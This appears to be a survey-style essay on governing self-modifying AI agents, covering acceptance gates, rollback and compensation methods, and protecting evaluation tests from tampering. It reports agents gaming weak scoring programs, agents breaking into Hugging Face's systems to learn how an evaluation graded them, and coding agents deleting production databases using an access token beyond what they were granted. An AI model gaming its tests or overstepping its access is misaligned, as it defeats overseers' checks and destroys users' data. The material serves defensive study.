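Ganesan added the spending cap after one run cost $7.15 and pushed a $10 session to almost $14. The kernel checks the total before each call to the model, so the last call can still exceed the cap slightly.

Databases have no real equivalent to the review of large gains, because a fifteenfold speedup there may only mean that a useful index was missing. An agent's score can also jump because the agent has found a flaw in the test. People review only gains above the limit, where a flaw is most suspected, so an agent that exploited one for a gain of 0.2 would pass.

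The system improved on four published results in quantum information in six days, with about $180 spent on model use. One improvement was a shorter circuit for preparing an error-corrected quantum state. In a later project, it redesigned part of a chip so that each calculation used 78 per cent less energy in simulation.

None of this came from self-modification. Only one self-written change reached the gate. It consisted of four pieces of advice drawn from earlier runs, such as trying a restricted search for a minute before committing the budget to it. With this advice, the score on the first set of tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944, and the second set stayed at a perfect 1.000. But the agent ran more experiments and cost 2.02 times as much, so the kernel rejected the change. Ganesan notes that the gain was small enough to be noise. Ganesan personally made the harness changes that did matter,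 chiefly new search strategies for mathematics and machine learning. The gate's limits on lost quality and large gains have not yet been tested.

The kernel's quality limit could also let small losses add up over several decisions. The kernel compares each new version with the current one and, as Ganesan describes the rule, doesn't require an improvement, so ten accepted edits that each lost 0.03 would lower the score by 0.3. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes comparing important abilities with a fixed earlier version so that such losses can't build up unnoticed. Lonkar would also require new test data for every candidate and a canary stage after the tests, but has tried only the statistical part, in a simulation without a real agent.

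### LinkedIn's support agent

LinkedIn has used these methods with customers. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers support questions, handles cancellations and directs people to the right human team. As with the cache, a separate program does the tuning, so the agent doesn't edit its own prompt. The program generates many prompts, scores them, combines the best and repeats the process, usually once a week.

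For two weeks, LinkedIn randomly assigned half of its users to the new system and half to the old one, which had a handwritten prompt.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Product questions resolved without a person | 33.7% | 42.7% |
| Cancellations completed without a person | 61.9% | 66.6% |
| Requests sent to the right human team | 38.2% | 68.8% |

The first two rows come from tens of thousands of conversations, and the third from 356 labelled decisions per system. Customer satisfaction, complaints to moderators and response times did not get worse. These results are much stronger evidence than a benchmark, because real customers were using both systems at the same time.

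However, the new system also had a different way of searching help articles and a new evaluation method, so the result doesn't show how much the rewritten prompts contributed. The separate test of prompt rewriting used only 30 example requests, and the best prompt improved from 20 correct decisions to 22 in two rounds.

Wang and colleagues describe a full set of guardrails around the weekly changes but don't measure how well they work. A new prompt has to pass regression tests on recorded conversations and then a staged release, and the system can return to the previous version. If the AI components fail, customers go to human staff. LinkedIn tries new methods first in services with little traffic. The paper doesn't report how many prompts failed the tests or how many LinkedIn withdrew after release. Similar figures made it possible to judge Azure's indexing and Google's ECO.

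LinkedIn also treats its business rules as fixed limits. A candidate prompt that breaks one scores zero or is removed before selection, however well it does otherwise. Azure similarly protects unique indexes by never considering them for removal, which guarantees that the service won't drop one. LinkedIn has to keep checking the model's answers as well, because the model may break a business rule in a conversation even when the prompt contains all of them.

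*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers and found many controlled tests but few reports from sustained operation. The review also describes Anthropic's Claude Research, which sends out several agents to search for information. Their work can take so long that a software update arrives before they finish, a problem databases seldom have. Anthropic's engineers, who wrote these updates themselves, kept the old and new versions running side by side and moved traffic over gradually, so that agents already at work could finish on the version they had started with.

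## Can an agent's change to itself be undone?

When Azure drops an index that slowed queries down, the database loses no data, because the index held only copies of data still in the tables. An agent's edit to its own harness may overwrite an old value, change the order in which components run, or open a network connection that stays open after the edit is reversed. The edited agent may also send messages, spend money or delete files before anyone notices a problem.

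Suppose a company's support agent rewrites its refund tool one evening and makes a mistake. By morning it has wrongly marked 200 orders as refunded, paid out the money and e-mailed the customers. Restoring the old tool takes seconds and prevents further wrong refunds. The order records are harder to repair. If the company restores the previous evening's backup, it loses every order placed since, so someone has to find the 200 records and correct them individually. Restoring a backup cannot reverse the payments or recall the e-mails, because they have already left the company's systems.

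### Restoring code, data and the sandbox

Exo, the harness whose guardian decides which edits take effect, can separately restore an agent's code, stored data and sandbox to earlier states. It restores code by reactivating an earlier version, which has to pass the guardian's test again. It keeps old versions of stored data, such as the agent's memories and saved files, and can start a new branch from an earlier point in the history. It restores the sandbox from snapshots. The agent keeps its record of the failed edit throughout.

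If an agent's code can be rolled back separately from its data, the agent can abandon a bad tool and keep the files it made with that tool. But the code and data may no longer be compatible. If an edit changes the format of the agent's memories and only the code is rolled back, the old code may be unable to read the newer memories.

When Exo uses Docker, a common tool for running programs in isolation, its snapshots omit the working memory of running programs and any source code that the sandbox shares with the host machine. Krentsel and colleagues also state that rollback doesn't reverse effects outside the system, which need a recovery method designed for the particular task.

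### Compensating for what can't be reversed

Database researchers have worked on how to undo changes for decades. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) sorts a program's actions by whether a system needs to undo them and whether it can. A change to a temporary file needs no undoing. A system can undo a change to a database record if it has logged the old value. It can't undo a payment from a cash dispenser, which Gray calls a "real" action.

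A compensating transaction is a further action that makes up for a completed one. An employer that has underpaid someone, for example, pays the difference. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) applied this idea to database transactions that run so long that they hold up others. They split such a transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga. The database guarantees that either every step finishes or compensating transactions make up for the steps already taken.

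Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for cloud developers, explains why compensation is weaker than rollback. Compensation may not restore the starting state. For example, a customer who cancels a flight may not get a full refund. Developers also have to write the compensation separately for each application. It can fail partway and need to run again, so each step should be safe to repeat. Setting an order's refund to $20 twice does no harm, but repeating an instruction to pay $20 would pay the customer twice.

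The guide also recommends delaying irreversible steps until all critical checks have succeeded. Microsoft calls the point of no return in a saga the "pivot transaction". In the refund example, the agent could put payments in a queue overnight, and a separate program could compare their total with a normal night's before releasing them. Until then, undoing a refund would only mean removing it from the queue. Customers would wait longer for their money, though, and an agent that repairs a failing server can't put off its actions until morning.

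### EvoUndo's recovery test

Undoing an edit can be difficult even when all its effects are inside the harness. One approach is to store an undo step with every change. *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (Shi, Zhang and Cui, 2026) describes Cordis, a framework that does this. When someone removes a component, it runs the undo steps for everything the component changed. Most software has no such mechanism. Of the 100 most-installed extensions for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, 87 contain code that can't be unloaded without restarting a process that all the extensions share.

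An undo step is only useful if it is correct, and in a self-modifying agent a language model may have to write it. Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, test these steps before the harness keeps an edit. The model writes the edit m, a program w that records the old state, and a recovery program u. From a starting state s, the test then runs as follows:

1. The program w records the old values that recovery will need.
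2. The harness applies m. It also produces a receipt, R, for anything the edit opens, such as a network connection, because a record made beforehand can't include it.
3. The recovery program tries to restore the old state from the changed state, the record and the receipt.
4. A verifier compares the result with the original.

The edit passes from this starting state if

u(m(s), w(s), R) ≃ s

where ≃ means that the two states match in everything the harness depends on. Details such as file timestamps may differ.

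In the paper's simplest example, an edit changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. The changed state contains only the 60, so w has to save the 30. It also has to record whether the setting existed before the edit, because in another starting state it may not have, and the recovery program must then delete it. A program that always wrote 30 would pass the test from the first state but fail from the second, so EvoUndo repeats the test from many starting states.

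Another edit inserts a rate limiter, which restricts how many requests get through, at the front of a chain of components. Restoring a single value can't reverse this. If the recovery program removes "the rate limiter" by name, it works when the chain had none before, but it might remove the wrong one when the chain already had one further along. The order also matters, because a rate limiter placed after the login check doesn't protect that check from a flood of requests. The record therefore has to include each component's position.

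EvoUndo also checks whether the model has fully described its edit. The model lists the parts of the harness that the edit affects, and EvoUndo compares this list with the changes it observes. In a test with 300 incomplete lists, EvoUndo detected every omission.

### How often recovery failed

Sah and colleagues had a language model write one edit for each of 600 tasks. The harness improved with 478 of the edits, but 197 of those (41 per cent) failed the recovery test.

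| Part of the harness changed | Improved and recoverable | Improved but not recoverable | No improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| Tools | 38 | 47 | 15 |
| Chain of components | 1 | 75 | 24 |
| Event listeners (code that runs when something happens) | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| Files and connections | 26 | 35 | 39 |
| Several parts at once | 29 | 31 | 40 |

The 41 per cent figure depends heavily on this mix of tasks. An agent that mostly adjusted settings would have far fewer failures, and the time-limit example comes from the only group with no failures.

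The researchers then gave the model up to four attempts to repair each of the 197 failed recovery programs, without letting it change the edit. The model repaired none of them when given any of four ordinary forms of feedback about the failure, but repaired six when it started again without feedback.

Most of these repairs were impossible because the model had to write its programs in a small language with commands for settings, prompts, tools and the choice of model, but none for restoring a component's position in a chain. In that language, a fixed algorithm with full access to the test states could recover only 48 of the edits. After the researchers added commands for chains, listeners, files and connections, the algorithm could recover 191, and the model repaired 180.

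More precise feedback helped when the original language was sufficient. The model repaired none of the 48 edits when the feedback showed only which part of the harness was wrong, but it repaired 38 when the feedback also showed which values differed and the order of the changes.

The 180 repairs probably overstate what the method would achieve elsewhere, because the researchers chose the extra commands after studying these failures. On 300 new tasks, between 35 and 51 per cent ended with an acceptable recovery program, depending on how many starting states were used to test the model's programs during repair. With two states, 179 programs passed, but 30 of them failed a later test on 100 other states. With 20 states, 105 passed and none failed later, but the stricter check also rejected 47 programs that met the later standard.

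The main experiment also used a weak statistical rule. For its final check, a recovery program faced 20 ordinary starting states and 20 unusual ones, and had to succeed in at least 19 of each. The rule was meant to require a lower confidence bound of at least 0.85 on the success rate. But the formula, known as the Wald interval, gives 20 successes out of 20 a lower bound of 1, as though they ruled out any future failure. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, gives

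20 / (20 + 1.96²) = 0.84

By that measure, even a perfect score on either set of 20 states falls short of the 0.85 threshold. A perfect score on all 40 gives 0.91, and Sah and colleagues report that applying the Wilson interval to the combined 40 states would not have changed any decision. The accepted programs therefore have reasonable support when the two sets are taken together.

### Saved copies and later edits

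A simpler method did better than EvoUndo's generated programs. The researchers made one edit, then a second, legitimate edit, and tried to undo only the first.

| Method | Successes when the second edit changed a different part | Successes when it changed the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a copy of the whole harness | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the values the first edit changed | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
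| Run EvoUndo's recovery program | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring the whole harness always erased the second edit, just as restoring the company's backup would erase genuine orders. EvoUndo never succeeded where restoring the changed values failed. A generated program might still be needed to restore something that a saved copy can't, such as a live connection, but this comparison doesn't show that.

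Both selective methods did much worse when the second edit changed the same part of the harness as the first. An agent that keeps building on its own edits will therefore find the early ones harder to remove. A database, by contrast, can drop an index without disturbing those it created later.

All these tests used a simulated harness, and only two language models wrote recovery programs. The simulation leaves out other companies' services and any process the harness doesn't manage. EvoUndo could check that the support agent's old refund tool was back in place, but not whether anyone had recovered the money.

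### A clean-up that deleted a database

A recovery step can also cause damage. In February 2026, an AI coding agent deleted a live database while trying to remove resources it had created by mistake. The agent was changing a website's infrastructure rather than its own harness, but restoring an earlier version of its harness wouldn't have brought the database back. Grigorev gives a first-hand account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*.

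Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file. Grigorev had left this file on an old computer, so Terraform treated the account as empty and began creating duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

Grigorev then copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer to help the agent tell the two sets apart. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed a live platform for online courses. It said that deleting the duplicates through Terraform would be cleaner than removing them individually. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead. Terraform deleted everything listed in the old file, including the servers, the network and a database with two and a half years of students' work.

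Terraform executed the command correctly, but it used a list of the wrong resources. EvoUndo's receipts address this risk by recording what an edit created, so the recovery program can remove only those things.

The deletion request also removed the database's automatic backups. Grigorev could rebuild the servers and network fairly quickly from Terraform's written descriptions, but these contained none of the students' work. Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, about 24 hours after the deletion.

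Grigorev now keeps separate backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program restores the latest automatic backup to a new database and runs a query to confirm that it works. Deletion protection blocks accidental removal, and the agent may no longer run Terraform commands.

A similar deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the version of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of the whole account, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the data.

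Railway warns in its documentation that erasing a volume also deletes its backups, so they protect against mistakes in the data but not against loss of the volume. Railway still recovered all the data. It says it also keeps off-site backups for disasters, even for customers who haven't set up backups themselves.

Railway's control panel gave customers 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but the agent used a programming interface that deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. The delay makes a deletion reversible only if someone notices it within two days. People notice a missing database almost immediately, but they might take longer to notice a few wrongly changed records.

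## What if the system can alter or exploit the test that judges it?

Rollback starts only after a test or a person detects harm. Operators of self-tuning databases can rely on their tests partly because the tuner can't alter those tests. Azure's index tuner can't change the clock that times the queries, and it has no model of the validation process. Someone who knew validation ends after 72 hours could propose an index that helps until then and does harm afterwards. The tuner works from past queries and estimated resource use, so it would do this only by accident.

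An agent that edits its own harness may have neither limitation. If its permissions allow, it can write code that changes a test. It can also read a description of the test and work out what would earn a high score.

### Luck, flawed tests and altered tests

An edit can score well without being an improvement because it was lucky, because the test rewards the wrong thing, or because the agent changed the test. The effects of luck and of a flawed test add up:

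measured gain = real gain + luck + effect of the test's flaws

In an invented example, a company counts a support conversation as resolved if the customer doesn't write again within a day. Its agent proposes three edits to its own instructions. The figures are percentage points, and the last column assumes enough new conversations for random variation to average out.

| Edit | Real gain | Luck in first test | Effect of the flaw | First test | Retest |
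|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain refunds more clearly | +2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Reword the greeting | 0 | +4 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| Ask customers to wait two days for a reply | −3 | 0 | +10 | +7 | +7 |

The retest, which is the usual remedy for selection bias, shows that the new greeting is useless. But the request to wait still gains 7 points, because customers who expect a reply in two days don't write again within one day. More data would only give the gate stronger statistical support for this harmful edit. An error budget wouldn't help either, because it only limits mistakes caused by luck. The company needs a better test, such as asking customers whether the agent solved their problem.

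If the agent could edit the test, it could make the measured gain any number it chose. Denying it write access prevents this but does not fix any flaw in the test that it could exploit.

A tuner can exploit a flaw in its test even if it has no model of that test. This happened at Société Générale, where cancelled replays looked misleadingly fast. Language-model agents can look for such flaws deliberately, and they can choose from far more actions than a tuner with ten knobs.

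### What agents have done

Ganesan reports that agents in the Infinity Machine exploited weak scoring programs four times, usually within one round of attempts. These agents were submitting solutions to research problems, not editing their own harness. But the system also uses scored tasks to decide whether to keep a harness edit, so a scoring flaw could let a bad edit through.

In one task, agents had to build the smallest neural network that could add two ten-digit numbers. Within two and a half minutes, one agent reported a network with a single parameter, or adjustable number, though a stricter count gave five. In another task, a generous rule for partial credit let an unconfirmed result outscore a confirmed one. The other two incidents occurred in a search for planets in telescope data, where agents submitted many worthless detections to earn more credit.

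Of 104 recorded runs, 39 scored higher than their starting solution. In eight of those 39, the gain came at least partly from a scoring program that Ganesan later corrected. Two of the tests hidden from the agents were exploitable for a full round before Ganesan fixed them.

In two of the four incidents, the agents described the exploit in their notes or final reports before Ganesan found it in the scores. Other agents reported errors in the test software, including two that found that a checking program they had been given crashed. Reading agents' notes is therefore an easy check, but it works only while agents write down what they are doing.

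The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrote its own code, also gamed its tests, as its designers documented and Ganesan notes. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a more serious incident, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues nearly 60 threats to agents that change themselves, including agents that change their model weights. Most involve an attacker, but a dozen don't. For example, an agent may create an unsafe tool, remove a safety filter, gradually acquire more permissions or carry users' private data into later versions.

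Some of these failures can happen without any intent to deceive. If a safety check slows an agent down and the test counts only finished tasks, a version without the check will score higher. Selecting for task performance can therefore discard safer versions, an effect the survey calls the "safety tax".

### Keeping the test out of reach

The usual response is to put everything that decides whether an edit is accepted outside the part the agent can change. Lin and colleagues explain that a permission check inside the editable part is one more component the agent can optimize.

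| Kept out of the agent's reach | What this prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test programs and hidden data | Changing the score, or fitting an edit to known answers | The test rewards the wrong thing |
| Passwords and access tokens | Reaching the test or the gate through another account | A tool the agent may use has too much power |
| History | Erasing evidence of a failure | The log doesn't record the harm |
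| The right to activate an edit | Putting a rejected edit into use | The gate accepts a harmful edit |

Agents in the Infinity Machine can't even read the scoring programs, hidden data or credentials, because none of these are in the agents' sandboxes. The kernel scores their solutions in a separate sandbox. It also records tool calls itself, so it doesn't rely on agents to report what they ran.

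The protection must cover every route to a lasting change. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent framework built around self-modification. Its security scanner blocked only one of the 40 when the attacks went through the agent's own process for changing itself.

Tayebati and colleagues state a similar limit for their self-healing harness. The agent can't edit the evaluator, the gate, the saved cases or the record of accepted rules, but they still assume that it doesn't try to defeat these controls. Their design doesn't defend against an agent that manipulates the evaluator's judgement or preserves a behaviour outside its saved rules. The design also can't detect harm that its scores don't measure, or damage to abilities that its saved cases don't test.

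The gate also doesn't prevent an agent from acting on an untested rule. If the system can't replay a rule, it uses a weaker check, the forward trial, during which the rule is already active.

### When the protected test is wrong

A test can be wrong even when the system cannot tamper with it. While developing their system, Tayebati and colleagues found that the judge, a language model scoring the agent's work, was marking it down for using the harness's own read-only tools. About 14 per cent of the explanations they sampled cited these tools as a problem, and 31 scores were wrongly set at zero. If the fault had remained, a rule telling the agent to stop consulting its saved rules might have raised its score. Clearer instructions to the judge reduced the share to 0.17 per cent and the false zeros to one.

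Hidden test data doesn't solve this problem if the visible and hidden tests share a flaw. For some of the Infinity Machine's tasks, the hidden score comes from running the same checking program again, so any error in that program appears in both scores.

Operators can check the test by running it on cases whose answers they know. The final version of Ganesan's planet-search checker accepted 47 of 60 known candidates in one group and 30 of 49 known planets in another. It accepted none of 80 random false claims, but a checker that wrongly accepted 3.7 per cent of such claims would have about a 5 per cent chance of rejecting all 80. Random false claims are also easier to reject than claims an agent has designed to pass.

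For tasks that agents create themselves, the Infinity Machine has a second agent look for invalid solutions that the checking program would accept. In each of three runs, the second agent made between 18 and 24 attempts, and the checker rejected them all. A third agent later checked the final result with its own program, without seeing the original checker.

These precautions still missed a reversed score. In one of the three runs, the task was to sort 31 items with a fixed sequence of as few comparisons as possible. The best known sequence used 180. The agent that wrote the task set the ends of the scoring range the wrong way round, which amounted to this formula:

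score = (number of comparisons − 175) / 11

A sequence with 186 comparisons therefore scored 1, and the record scored 0.455. A new record of 179 would have scored 0.364, so the system would have counted it as worse and left it out of the final report.

No agent found such a sequence, so the error didn't affect the outcome. The second agent had looked for invalid solutions that passed, but the fault was in how the program ranked valid ones. Ganesan proposes also checking that, among known solutions, better ones receive higher scores.

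Improving a test in this way doesn't reveal harm that nobody measures. Tayebati and colleagues score task performance, so a rule that increases task completion by exposing more customer data could pass. Operators could add a score for permission violations, and the gate would then reject rules that worsened that score, but they would first have to recognize the danger and find a way to measure it.

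### How much protection is worth having?

An engineer could reasonably object that most bad edits are ordinary mistakes. The rules that Tayebati and colleagues' replay test rejected had either failed to help or damaged something else, and ordinary regression tests are designed to catch both. In the Infinity Machine, 58 of 104 runs produced no gain. Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden tests or escape a sandbox.

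The survey's ratings don't contradict this, because they describe how serious a threat could be, not how often it occurs. Lin and colleagues divide self-changing agents into 25 combinations of component and stage, and judge that 17 face critical threats with no effective defence. They also say that such agents have no fixed part on which to base a defence. This is true of an agent that can change every part of itself, but Exo and the Infinity Machine both have protected parts.

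Protection can also block useful changes. The Infinity Machine gives each agent a search strategy from a list, which the system couldn't edit because it was in the protected kernel. Some strategies worked badly; agents told to be conservative, for example, often returned a record solution unchanged. Ganesan therefore replaced the mathematical strategies by hand, and the next session on one of the problems improved on the published result.

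Ganesan's own rule is to protect whatever would let an agent change its own grade and leave the rest editable. The strategies affect what an agent tries, not how the kernel scores it, so by that rule they could have been editable. Ganesan now plans to let the system propose new strategies through the gate.

The case for lighter protection is weaker where it relies on the absence of observed tampering. Ganesan did not systematically search the agents' logs for tampering attempts, and Tayebati and colleagues did not test an adversarial agent. The results may also change as models improve.

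Anthropic faced a related question when it assessed the risk that its models might pursue harmful goals. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues separately that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that safeguards would probably limit catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the internal version of the report. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low, but attributes this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training.

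The same may be true of an acceptance gate that no agent has yet defeated. An operator who moves a self-modifying agent to a stronger model should therefore have that model look for flaws in the gate, even if the gate hasn't changed.
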